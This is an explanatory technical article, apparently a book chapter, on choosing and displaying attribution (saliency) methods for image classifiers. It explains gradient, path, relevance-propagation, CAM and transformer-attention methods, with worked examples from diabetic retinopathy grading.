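# Choosing and displaying attribution methods for image classifiers

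## What an attribution shows and why the choice is hard

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". Most classifiers today are deep neural networks. Training sets the millions of numbers inside such a network, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the network gave a particular answer. Attribution methods are meant to recover part of the reason. Given a trained classifier and one image, an attribution method assigns each pixel or region a number that should express how much it counted towards one of the scores. Most people see these numbers as a coloured heatmap laid over the image, called a "saliency map".

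Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, and two methods often highlight different parts of the same image. This disagreement matters most when someone will act on the explanation. Suppose a team has trained a network to grade photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a common complication of diabetes and a leading cause of blindness. The team wants to give eye doctors an explanation with each grade, so it must choose an attribution method and a way to display its output. Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019) studied a similar situation in *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, where they gave a model's predictions and explanation maps to ophthalmologists who were grading retinal photographs.

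### From pixels to a score

A colour photograph reaches the network as an array of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology*, resized their retinal photographs to 512 by 512 pixels, which makes 786,432 numbers per image. The network passes these through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them, and the weights are what training adjusts. The last layer produces one raw score per class, known as a logit, and a function named softmax converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

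p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy from 0 (none) to 4 (proliferative disease). Ayhan and colleagues merged grades 1 to 4 into a single "diseased" class, which leaves two outputs. Logits of 2 for "diseased" and 0 for "healthy" would give a disease probability of about 88%.

The gradient of a class score lists how fast the score changes with each input number. For class score S_c and pixel value x_i, the entry is ∂S_c/∂x_i, the rate of change when all other pixel values stay fixed. If the entry is 0.02, raising the pixel value by a small step raises the score by about 0.02 times that step. If the entry is negative, the score falls. Software computes all the entries in one backward pass through the network. Training uses the same method to compute gradients with respect to the network's weights, which stay fixed when explaining an image. The gradient describes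 only small changes to the image, and the network may respond quite differently when a whole lesion is removed.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a general definition of an attribution as a list of numbers, as long as the input, that distributes credit or blame for one prediction among the input features. The gradient is a simple example. This section concerns post hoc methods, which a user applies to a finished classifier without altering it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with intrinsic methods, where the explanation is part of the model's own computation. A post hoc method therefore doesn't reduce accuracy or require retraining, but its explanation comes from a second calculation, which may not match what the network did in the first. The explanation is also narrow.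 A high value on a patch of retina gives a location but doesn't show whether the patch's colour, shape or texture moved the score.

An attribution explains the score of one class, called the target class. A photograph therefore has a separate attribution for each grade, and the evidence for grade 3 may be in a different place from the evidence for grade 0. The attribution also depends on which form of the score is explained. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) explains the softmax probability instead of the logit, because the probability depends on the logits of all the classes and so reflects what favoured this label over the others. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) explains the difference between the logits of the predicted class and the runner-up, which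 is closer to a doctor's question of why the grade is 3 and not 2.

Many methods also need a baseline, a reference input that stands for missing information. If the network gives a photograph a score of 0.90 and an all-black image a score of 0.05, such a method divides the difference of 0.85 among the pixels. Sarpong and Commey list the all-zeros input, the average of the data, random training examples and a blurred copy of the image as common choices. None is neutral in every setting. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of X-rays, where black pixels can indicate a fracture. Integrated gradients, a widely used method, multiplies each pixel's distance from the baseline by an averaged gradient, so with a black baseline a black pixel receives zero attribution, however much the network relied on it. Retinal photographs raise a milder form of this concern,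 since hemorrhages (bleeding) and microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels) appear as dark regions.

An attribution is an array, and the display is a picture made from it. Making that picture requires further choices about scaling, colours, smoothing and overlay. Some choices come so early that they are easy to overlook. For example, most methods return three values per pixel, one for each colour channel, and someone has to decide how to merge them. In *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning*, Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues (2020) kept the largest of the three.

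### Four places where an explanation can go wrong

Sundararajan and colleagues give three reasons why a person may struggle to understand an explanation. The model may reason differently from the person, the attribution method may distort the model's operation, or the visualization may distort the attribution. Their remarks on how people use automated advice suggest a fourth reason, that the reader may draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate visualization. These problems can look identical on screen, but they need very different fixes.

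An unexpected highlight can reveal a fault in the model. In one retinal photograph that Sundararajan and colleagues examined, the display highlighted a notch in the image that is not a sign of disease. They suspect that certain makes of camera had supplied a large share of certain cases, so the network learned to use the notch as a clue. If so, the explanation worked and the model needs fixing. But unfamiliar evidence can also be valid. Van Craenendonck and colleagues describe how Poplin and colleagues trained networks to predict age and sex from retinal photographs. Ophthalmologists who inspected the heatmaps found that they mainly highlighted the blood vessels for age, and the optic disc, vessels and macula for sex. Later researchers followed this up and identified features of the disc and arteries that play a role in predicting sex.

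Errors of the method are harder to see, because the person looking at the picture has no independent view of what the network did. The black baseline is one source of them. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes another demonstration, in which Kindermans and colleagues added the same constant shift to every input image and adjusted the network's first layer to cancel it. The predictions stayed the same, but the attributions changed. Such errors are also difficult to separate from oddities of the model. For example, *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification* applied integrated gradients to RETFound, a large network for retinal images, and for one healthy eye the attribution covered broad areas that followed the blood vessels poorly. The paper takes this as a sign that RETFound responds to cues outside the vessels, but treats the map as qualitative evidence only. That caution is right,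 because a single map would look the same if the network had used the vessels and the method had failed to show it.

The display can mislead even when the model and the method both work correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues drew the same attribution in two ways for an eye that a panel of specialists and the network had both graded as severe. The plain version, with brightness proportional to the values, omitted many microaneurysms and hemorrhages, particularly in the lower right of the image. A version that cut off the extreme values showed them. A doctor who saw only the plain version could easily have concluded that the network had overlooked those lesions.

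A cluttered display may lead doctors to ignore the explanation altogether, which Sundararajan and colleagues call disuse. A display tuned to show doctors what they already expect invites misuse, since it confirms their opinion and hides the cases where the model differs from them for an interesting reason. Van Craenendonck and colleagues report that in the grading study by Taly and colleagues, heatmaps on eyes without retinopathy could cause graders to find disease that was not there, although the effect weakened as the graders gained experience. This probably happened because the graders took any highlighted spot for a suspected lesion, when it may have been evidence for "healthy". Better-looking heatmaps do not remove this risk and may add to it. *Playing the network backward* (2026) warns that sharper or more stable maps can create unwarranted confidence in a model if users treat them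 as causal guarantees.

The team can distinguish some of these possibilities with modest effort. It can paint over the notch and run the network again. A clear fall in the disease score would suggest that the network uses the notch. No change would be evidence against the attribution method, but not conclusive evidence, because the network may have other clues to the same camera. The team can also check the display against the raw numbers, and check how readers interpret it by asking doctors what they took the picture to mean.

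### Why there are so many methods

Sarpong and Commey surveyed 105 works, 56 of which introduced a method. One reason there are so many methods is that nobody can look up the correct attribution for a real photograph. As *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out, an explanation depends on the trained network, which may rely on shortcuts that no person would think of. A doctor's outline of a hemorrhage can't serve as the correct attribution, because it records where the disease is rather than what the network used.

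*Saliency Maps* illustrates the problem with a photograph of a dog beside a book, which a standard network labels "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. Two gradient-based methods highlight the dog and some areas around the book. Grad-CAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer, highlights only the book. Grad-CAM could still be right, because we don't know whether the network based its label on the dog.

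Researchers can get around this with artificial images. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places geometric shapes on busy backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?* and draws the backgrounds for all six classes from the same pool, so only the shape indicates the class. The correct region is therefore known, and a method that misses it has failed. But a method that finds the shape may not perform well on retinal images, and while that is uncertain, new methods can accumulate without replacing old ones.

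A second reason is that "important" has several meanings. A photograph might contain two hemorrhages, either of which is enough to raise the "diseased" score from 0 to its maximum of 1. A gradient method, which measures the effect of a slight change to one hemorrhage, gives each a 0 because the score is already at its maximum. A method that covers one region at a time also gives each a 0, because the other hemorrhage keeps the score at 1. A method that compares the photograph with a baseline containing neither hemorrhage, and divides the difference equally, gives each 0.5. All three calculations are correct, but a doctor who saw the zeros would think the network had not used either hemorrhage.

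Even an artificial test has to be based on one of these meanings. For instance, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) builds its reference answers from how the model's output changes when the input is altered.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction (1 would mean an identical ordering of the features). They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements. The argument is persuasive for methods that faithfully compute what they define. It cannot be used to defend a method whose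 output hardly depends on the trained network, and some of the disagreement may well come from such methods.

New network designs have added to the list of methods. Grad-CAM requires a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Many newer classifiers are transformers, which weigh image patches against one another through a mechanism called attention, and researchers have developed ways to display those attention weights. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) lists attention visualization alongside four newer relatives of Grad-CAM and notes that the reliability of such maps remains controversial. Access to the model also limits the choice. One computational biologist whom Boggust and colleagues interviewed uses proprietary models through a web page, which rules out every method that needs the network's internals.

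### How people choose, and the order of the decisions

With so many methods available, users tend to choose ones that others have used. Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people, eight of whom had used attribution methods in research, consulting or biology. All eight had picked their method because it was popular in earlier work, and two also because it was easy to implement. They rarely considered how the algorithms differed or checked whether a method suited their task, and they were often unsure whether they had chosen well. Boggust and colleagues call such reasons unprincipled and propose standard documentation as a remedy. They recruited their small sample through their own contacts and an open call, so we can't tell from it how common the habit is. The medical literature is consistent with the interviews, though. Van Craenendonck and colleagues observe that studies there typically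 apply a single technique to a small selection of images.

Popularity is of some use as a guide, because a popular method has working code and has usually been tested more than an obscure one. But its reputation comes from other people's networks and images, and the results may not carry over. When Van Craenendonck and colleagues combined three retinopathy networks with ten methods, the overlap between the most highlighted regions and the lesions that experts had marked ranged from 0.21 to 0.51, where 1 is full agreement. This score measures plausibility, the match with what a person expects to be important, and a low value could mean a poor method or a network that relies on unusual image features. Still, a spread that large is reason enough for the retinal team to make its own choice instead of adopting a method because it is popular.

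The team has five decisions to make, and the order matters because no display can restore information that the attribution lacks, and doctors' approval at the end does not prove that the attribution reflects the model.

1. The question. A doctor who wants to know why this eye received grade 3 and not grade 2 needs a different target from a developer who suspects that the network has learned to recognise cameras.
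2. The candidates. The network's design, the team's access to its internals and the available computing time will exclude some methods. The team can then shortlist those whose definition of importance fits the question.
3. Tests on the model. Using its own network and photographs, the team checks whether the attributions change when the network changes, and whether the regions they mark affect the score.
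4. The display. The team sets the scaling, colours and overlay, and compares the picture with the numbers behind it.
5. Tests with users. Doctors work with the display on real cases, and the team records what they conclude and how accurately they grade, separately from which version they like.

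## Methods that use the network's gradients and internal signals

A team with full access to its own network can choose among 23 common methods that use the network's gradients or internal signals. All of them begin with a forward pass, which runs the photograph through the network and saves the output of every layer. Gradient methods then compute how the class score responds to changes in the pixels. Backward-rule methods send the score back through the layers and divide it among the inputs. Activation-map methods combine the outputs of a late layer, and attention methods use the weights with which a transformer mixes its image patches. Most of these methods date from 2013 to 2021 and grew out of work on convolutional networks. Much of the useful evidence on how well they suit transformers appeared in 2025 and 2026.

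### Gradients at the pixels

The plain gradient, from 2013, is the simplest method. It uses the gradient of the class score F_c as the attribution, usually without the sign:

M(x) = |∂F_c(x)/∂x|

A high value means the score is sensitive to the pixel, not that the pixel contributed to the score. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate the difference with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output to 0. This flattening, known as saturation, is also why a gradient method gave both hemorrhages a zero in the earlier example.

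Gradient × Input (2016) multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, giving x_i · ∂F_c/∂x_i. In a linear model, this product is exactly what each pixel adds to the score. With weights of 2 and −1 and pixel values of 3 and 4, the contributions are 6 and −4, while the gradient alone gives only the weights. Deep networks are not linear, and the product has the same saturation problem as the gradient. It also leaves out the biases, the constants that a network adds at each layer.

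FullGrad (2019) puts the biases back. In a network built from ReLUs, the score splits exactly into an input part and a bias part:

F_c(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂F_c/∂x_i + Σ_b b · ∂F_c/∂b

For f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) at x = 1, the output is 1, Gradient × Input gives 2, and the bias contributes the remaining −1. In a convolutional network, each bias acts at every location of a feature map, so its contributions also form a map. FullGrad takes absolute values, rescales the maps from all layers, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them up. Somani, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Propagating Transparency*, say that FullGrad satisfies completeness, meaning that the parts add up to the score. This is true of the decomposition into input and bias terms but not of the finished map, because taking absolute values and rescaling change the sum.

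SmoothGrad (2017) tackles the noisy look of gradients. It adds random noise to the image N times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results:

M(x) = (1/N) Σ_n ∂F_c(x + noise_n)/∂x

VarGrad (2018) uses the same noisy copies as SmoothGrad but takes the variance of the gradients instead of their mean. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) points out that SmoothGrad returns the model's weights when the model is linear, since the gradient is the same for every copy. VarGrad would return zero for every pixel of that model, however heavily the model weighted it. So VarGrad marks the places where the network's sensitivity varies, which may not be the places that matter. The gain from SmoothGrad seems to be mainly visual. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, added it to other methods and found more concentrated maps but no substantial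 improvement in faithfulness or robustness.

### Gradients along a path

Integrated gradients (IG, 2017) avoids saturation by measuring the gradient at many points between a baseline x' and the image x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

With a black baseline, the software creates a series of images that brighten from black to the photograph. It computes the gradient at each image, averages the gradients for each pixel, and multiplies each average by the pixel's difference from the baseline. In the one-input network above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1, which is the full change in the output.

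The sum comes out right for every network of this kind, by the fundamental theorem of calculus:

Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x')

In practice the software approximates the integral with a finite sum, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan say takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. The team can use the equation to check the approximation. If the attributions add up to 0.70 but the score rose by 0.85, the team needs more steps.

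Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how much each pixel receives, and any path from the baseline to the image yields a complete attribution. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole change to the input with value 1, because that input is smaller all along the straight line. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory and averages over every order of switching on the inputs, gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan prefer the straight line partly because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but they concede that choosing between these two attributions is somewhat subjective.

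Several later methods keep the formula and change the path or the baseline. Expected Gradients draws baselines at random from a set of real images and averages over them:

EG_i(x) = E[(x_i − x'_i) · ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i]

Here E is the average over random baselines x' and random positions α between 0 and 1. The values add up to the difference between this image's score and the average score of the baseline images. For the retinal team, they would explain how this eye differs from a typical eye in the collection. Klein and colleagues treat Expected Gradients and GradientSHAP as the same method, which ranked first in their comparison.

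Blur IG follows a path from a heavily blurred copy to the sharp photograph. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, write L(α) for the image at blur level α and accumulate the gradient as the blur disappears:

BlurIG = ∫_∞⁰ ∂F(L)/∂L · ∂L/∂α dα

Blur IG requires the user to choose only a maximum blur strong enough to remove all information, not a baseline image. Xu and colleagues argue that blurring is also safer than fading in from random noise, because Gaussian blurring can only destroy structure, while noise can create shapes that the photograph never contained. Blur IG also shows at what level of detail the evidence appears. For a "Maltese dog", most of the attribution built up in the last, sharpest part of the path, while for a "steel arch bridge" it built up earlier, when the image was still coarse. For a container of eggnog, Blur IG highlighted the packaging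 label, while Grad-CAM and integrated gradients highlighted the top of the container. The network classified similar containers without a label as "water jug", which supports the Blur IG result, although one picture can't show that the method is better in general.

Guided IG uses the network's gradients to choose the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients*, by Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, traces some of the noise in integrated gradients to the straight-line path. Along that line, the network is often far more sensitive to changes in other directions than to changes along the path. These irrelevant gradients are correlated from one step to the next, so they do not fully cancel over the whole path, and background pixels end up with sizeable values. At each step, Guided IG therefore computes the gradient and moves only the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest absolute gradients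 towards their final values. The method still satisfies completeness, but its steps must run in sequence, which makes it slower than ordinary integrated gradients on hardware that can process steps in parallel.

Guided IG's name causes confusion. Somani and colleagues describe the method as a combination of integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation, but its path rule is unrelated to Guided Backpropagation. Its cleaner maps are also not necessarily more faithful, since a path designed to avoid large gradients tends to produce less noise either way.

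XRAI (2019) assigns attribution to regions. It computes integrated gradients from a black and a white baseline, divides the image into overlapping segments of various sizes, and sums the attribution inside each. It then builds the map by adding segments in order of attribution per unit of area. Summing reduces the effect of single extreme pixels. However, the outlines come from the segmentation, which uses only the photograph, so a region that closely follows a blood vessel is not evidence that the network distinguished the vessel from its surroundings.

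### Backward passes with altered rules

Ordinary backpropagation passes the gradient signal backwards through the layers and sets it to zero at every ReLU whose input was negative in the forward pass. DeconvNet (2014) instead sets the signal to zero wherever the signal itself is negative, regardless of the forward input. Guided Backpropagation (2014) applies both rules. For example, suppose three ReLUs had forward inputs of 3, −1 and 2, and receive signals of −0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 from the layer above. Ordinary backpropagation passes on −0.5, 0 and 0.6, DeconvNet passes on 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and Guided Backpropagation passes on 0, 0 and 0.6.

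Guided Backpropagation removes the negative signals at every layer, which gives crisp pictures but also removes much of what separates one class from another. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog whose maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are nearly identical. A doctor who asks why an eye received grade 3 instead of grade 2 would learn little from such a map.

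Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP, 2015) starts from the class score instead of a derivative and treats it as an amount to divide up, known as relevance. The rule splits the relevance R_k of each neuron k among the neurons j that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied:

R_j = Σ_k [a_j w_jk / (ε + Σ_i a_i w_ik)] R_k

Here a is a neuron's activation, w is the weight of a connection, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Consider a neuron with relevance 3 that received 2 from one input and −0.5 from another, which makes 1.5 in total. Ignoring ε, the inputs receive 3 × 2/1.5 = 4 and 3 × (−0.5)/1.5 = −1, which still add up to 3. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, state this conservation property for the whole network:

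Σ_j R_j (layer l) = Σ_i R_i (layer l + 1) = f_c(x)

In practice ε and the biases can absorb some of the relevance.

LRP is a family of rules. A popular one, the z⁺ rule, counts only positive contributions, so the two inputs above would receive 3 and 0. Deep Taylor Decomposition (2017) justifies such rules mathematically. For each neuron, it looks for a root point, a nearby set of inputs for which the neuron's relevance is zero, and approximates the relevance linearly around that point. Different root points lead to different rules, including z⁺. Klein and colleagues switched between three LRP rules depending on the network, so a paper that reports using "LRP" without naming the rules hasn't fully specified its method.

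DeepLIFT (2017) compares each neuron's activation on the image with its activation on a baseline. It uses the slope of the line between these two states instead of the gradient at one point. In the one-input network, the output rises by 1 while the input rises by 2, which gives a slope of 0.5 and a contribution of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Contributions again add up to the change in the score, but DeepLIFT needs only one extra forward pass instead of dozens of gradients. DeepLIFT SHAP (2017) approximates Shapley values by averaging DeepLIFT's results over many baselines.

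Sundararajan, Taly and Yan object to LRP and DeepLIFT because these methods can give different attributions for two networks that produce the same output for every possible image. Ordinary gradients avoid this problem because they obey the chain rule, which doesn't hold for the large steps that DeepLIFT takes. The difference may be acceptable to someone who wants to understand how a particular network computed its score. But it should worry someone who wants to know which parts of the retina the grade depends on, since an irrelevant detail of how the network is built can change the answer.

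### Maps from a late layer

A convolutional network's last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids known as feature maps. Each feature map A^k records where in the image a certain learned pattern occurs. Class activation mapping (CAM, 2016) applies to networks that average each feature map over all its Z cells and then compute a weighted sum. The score, leaving aside any bias, is

S_c = Σ_k w_k^c · (1/Z) Σ_ij A_ij^k

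Swapping the order of the sums shows how much each cell contributes, and CAM displays Σ_k w_k^c A_ij^k. CAM needs no backward pass, but many networks don't have the structure it requires. Selvaraju and colleagues report an example in which rebuilding and retraining a network for CAM raised its classification error by about three percentage points.

Grad-CAM (2016) removes the restriction by obtaining the weights from gradients. It averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map, uses the averages as weights, and removes negative values at the end:

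α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y_c/∂A_ij^k

L_c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A^k)

For example, suppose a network has two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells, [[1,0],[0,0]] and [[0,0],[0,2]]. The first map's pattern occurs in the top left corner, and the second's occurs more strongly in the bottom right. The gradients for the first map are 0.5 in all four cells. For the second map, they are 0.5 in the bottom right cell and −0.5 in the other three. Averaging each map's gradients gives weights of 0.5 and −0.25.

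1. Multiplying each map by its weight gives [[0.5,0],[0,0]] and [[0,0],[0,−0.5]].
2. Adding them gives [[0.5,0],[0,−0.5]].
3. The ReLU sets the negative cell to zero and leaves [[0.5,0],[0,0]].

The finished map highlights only the top left corner. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative cells because these probably belong to other classes, and they found that maps without this step located objects less accurately. However, removing negative cells makes a region that counted against the class look the same as one that had no influence.

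Averaging the gradients can also make Grad-CAM discard relevant cells. In the example, the gradient in the bottom right corner was positive, so a stronger response there would have raised the score. Grad-CAM discarded that corner because the average gradient over all four cells was negative. LayerCAM (2021) gives every cell its own weight, equal to its gradient if that is positive and zero otherwise. For the same example, it returns [[0.5,0],[0,1]], which marks the bottom right corner as the most important. HiResCAM, which *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes as an attempt to make Grad-CAM more faithful, also multiplies each cell's activation by its own gradient but keeps the negative gradients.

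Grad-CAM++ (2018) was a response to photographs with several objects of the same class, where Grad-CAM tends to favour the largest. It keeps one weight per feature map, but computes it as a weighted sum of the positive gradients. The weight of each cell is

α_ij = D₂ / (2·D₂ + Σ_ab A_ab · D₃)

where D₂ and D₃ are the second and third derivatives of the class score with respect to that cell. Implementations usually approximate these by powers of the first derivative, so one backward pass is enough. The fraction becomes unstable when its denominator approaches zero, which turns out to be a problem for some transformers. Two further relatives, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, obtain their weights by making changes and watching the score, as the methods of the next section do.

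### Why some maps are smooth and others speckled

The texture of a map depends largely on the layer where the calculation ends. Many networks reduce a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells at the last convolutional layer, so each cell stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Grad-CAM stretches this grid to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the points between cell centres with weighted averages. Halfway between a cell with value 0.8 and a neighbour with value 0.2, the display shows 0.5. The smoothness of the resulting blob comes from this stretching and holds no information about the network. A microaneurysm a few pixels wide shares its cell with the healthy tissue around it, so the map can't distinguish them.

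Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM became much worse at separating classes as they moved to earlier layers. LayerCAM works better at these layers because it doesn't average the gradients over the whole image.

Pixel gradients, by contrast, look speckled because each pixel receives its own value, and neighbouring values can differ greatly. Part of this speckle comes from the way networks shrink images. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) demonstrates this with a 2 × 2 filter, [[1,1],[1,−1]], that moves across an image in steps of two pixels, so each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. The gradient of the summed outputs is then 1 for three pixels in each 2 × 2 block and −1 for the fourth, whatever the image shows. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes a more extreme case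 in the widely used ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, where some single-pixel filters also move in steps of two, so only a quarter of the positions receive any gradient through those layers.

Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block, also sends the whole gradient to one position in the block. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) compared networks with max-pooling and average-pooling and identified max-pooling as a primary source of the fine-grained noise. The noise correctly describes how the network responds to tiny changes in single pixels, so it isn't a numerical error, but doctors rarely want to know about those changes.

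Methods that multiply by the image add a third texture, the photograph's own. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports that, for a linear model with random weights, the gradient looks like white noise while integrated gradients produces a noisy version of the input. The blood vessels may therefore be recognisable in a map because of the multiplication, not because of anything the network has learned.

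### Attention maps and transformers

A vision transformer cuts the photograph into patches, typically of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers known as a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patch tokens, and the original design adds one class token, from which the network reads its answer. Each layer mixes the tokens by means of an attention matrix

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

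where Q and K are two learned transformations of the tokens and d is their length. Row i of A shows how much token i draws from each of the others, and the entries in a row add up to one. A layer computes several such matrices in parallel, known as heads.

Raw attention averages the class token's row of the last layer's attention matrix over the heads. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes how to turn any set of patch values into a picture by dropping the class token, arranging the remaining 196 values in a 14 by 14 grid and interpolating to the size of the image. The weakness of raw attention is that by the last layer each token already contains information from other patches.

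Attention rollout (2020) tries to follow that earlier mixing. It adds the identity matrix I to each layer's attention, because each token also passes through the layer directly, and multiplies the layers together:

R_L = ½(A_L + I) · R_{L−1}, with R_0 = I

Suppose patch 1 takes all its attention from patch 2 in the first layer, and the class token takes all its attention from patch 1 in the second. Raw attention gives patch 1 a value of 1 and patch 2 a value of 0. Rollout gives each of them 0.25 and leaves 0.5 with the class token. Rollout doesn't use the class score, so its map is the same for every target class. It also ignores what the tokens contain and how the rest of each layer transforms them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* calls rollout empirically motivated and not theoretically justified.

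LRP-based attention (Chefer et al., 2021) makes the map specific to a class. It multiplies each attention entry's relevance by the gradient of the class score with respect to that entry, keeps the positive values, averages over the heads and combines the layers as rollout does. AttnLRP (2024) extends LRP through the whole attention block, where attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image. For a product x · y, Gradient × Input assigns x · y to each factor and so counts the output twice. AttnLRP instead assigns half of the relevance to each factor. It also treats the softmax as locally linear and preserves the total relevance.

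*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same double counting in another way. It writes a transformer layer as F(X) = L(X)X + B, where the matrix L depends on the input X. The derivative then contains L and a second term for the change in L. For example, if L(x) = x, the output at x = 3 is 9 and the derivative is 6, but the input was multiplied by only 3. DAVE keeps only L, then averages over slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the image. The averaging suppresses the grid pattern that appears when gradients pass through the patches. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) also observed this pattern in a transformer but not in two convolutional networks. In one demonstration, the DAVE map stayed on the same features when the photograph was rotated by five degrees and shifted slightly, while the AttnLRP map changed. Some of this stability is expected,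 because DAVE averages over such changes.

In recent tests on transformers of the original design, methods that use the class score tended to do better than attention alone, though not all did. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) removed patches in order of importance and scored how well the order matched the network's response. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, rollout scored 0.27, LRP 0.34 and the paper's own method, BiCAM, 0.38. The gap between rollout and LRP was wider on a smaller two-class test, where they scored 0.15 and 0.40. LRP's lead over rollout is more credible than BiCAM's lead because the paper introduced neither of the older methods.

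Grad-CAM did worse than rollout in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026). The test deleted the highest-ranked areas first, so a lower score is better. Rollout scored 0.21, last-layer attention 0.37, and Grad-CAM 0.49, no better than a random map (0.48). The choice of layer may explain part of this failure. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a transformer classifies from the class token alone, its final patch tokens receive no gradient. That study applied Grad-CAM at the start of the last block, and the map's peak fell inside the object's bounding box in 93% of images, against about 61% for a random point. On MVTec, a set of photographs of manufactured parts, both attention methods in the inspection study did worse than RISE, which masks random parts of the image.

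Even AttnLRP doesn't trace relevance to the positional encodings, which a transformer adds to each token to record where its patch was. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) built maps from the relevance of these encodings alone, and they did about as well in removal tests as AttnLRP's maps. This is strong evidence that AttnLRP's maps omit a useful part of the signal.

Newer transformers cause more basic failures. Swin limits attention to small windows, PVT shrinks the grid before computing attention, and EfficientViT replaces the softmax with a cheaper linear formula. None of these has a class token whose attention covers the whole image, so rollout is undefined for them. Nishankar and colleagues benchmarked 13 methods on eight networks and could apply rollout and AttnLRP to only one of the seven transformers. Grad-CAM still found the object on most of the others but fell to 55% on the larger EfficientViT,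 worse than a random point.

Two papers by Nishankar and largely the same co-authors give conflicting reasons for the failure. *HiLRP* attributes it to a missing spatial feature map in EfficientViT. *Does Explainability Transfer?*, published a month earlier, reports that the map exists and has the usual 7 by 7 cells, but that its values are much flatter than Swin's because linear attention spreads information across the whole image. The earlier explanation is more convincing because it rests on a check of the actual output, although the paper measured the flatness on only 20 images.

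Grad-CAM++ instead fails on the original transformer design, where tiny changes to the image drastically altered its maps. In a repeat test on 100 images, the median instability score was 2.0, but the mean was 18.1 and the worst image reached 523. On MaxViT, which also mixes information globally, Grad-CAM++ produced no valid map for 78 of the 100 images. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the problem to the denominator in the weight formula, where terms from many tokens can cancel out. This explanation fits the results on Swin and PVT, where attention is local or reduced and Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ were almost equally stable.

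Failures of LRP are harder to notice. When Nishankar and colleagues applied attention-aware LRP to five newer transformers without adding rules for their special layers, the total relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew to several times the class score. The maps still located the object well, because a map whose values add up to zero still has a highest point. To fix this, they developed HiLRP, which reduces the layers of these networks to four kinds of operation and gives each a rule that conserves total relevance. HiLRP reached 97% on EfficientViT by the same pointing measure, but so far the evidence comes only from the group that developed it. Any team that uses LRP can easily run the same check by adding up the attribution and comparing the total with the class score.

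For a convolutional network, the retinal team can shortlist methods from any of the first three families. For an original-design transformer, Chefer's method and AttnLRP have better support than raw attention or rollout, and Grad-CAM requires a careful choice of layer. For newer transformers, integrated gradients at least remains well defined, and Grad-CAM is a reasonable candidate that takes little compute, unless the attention is linear.

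### The methods side by side

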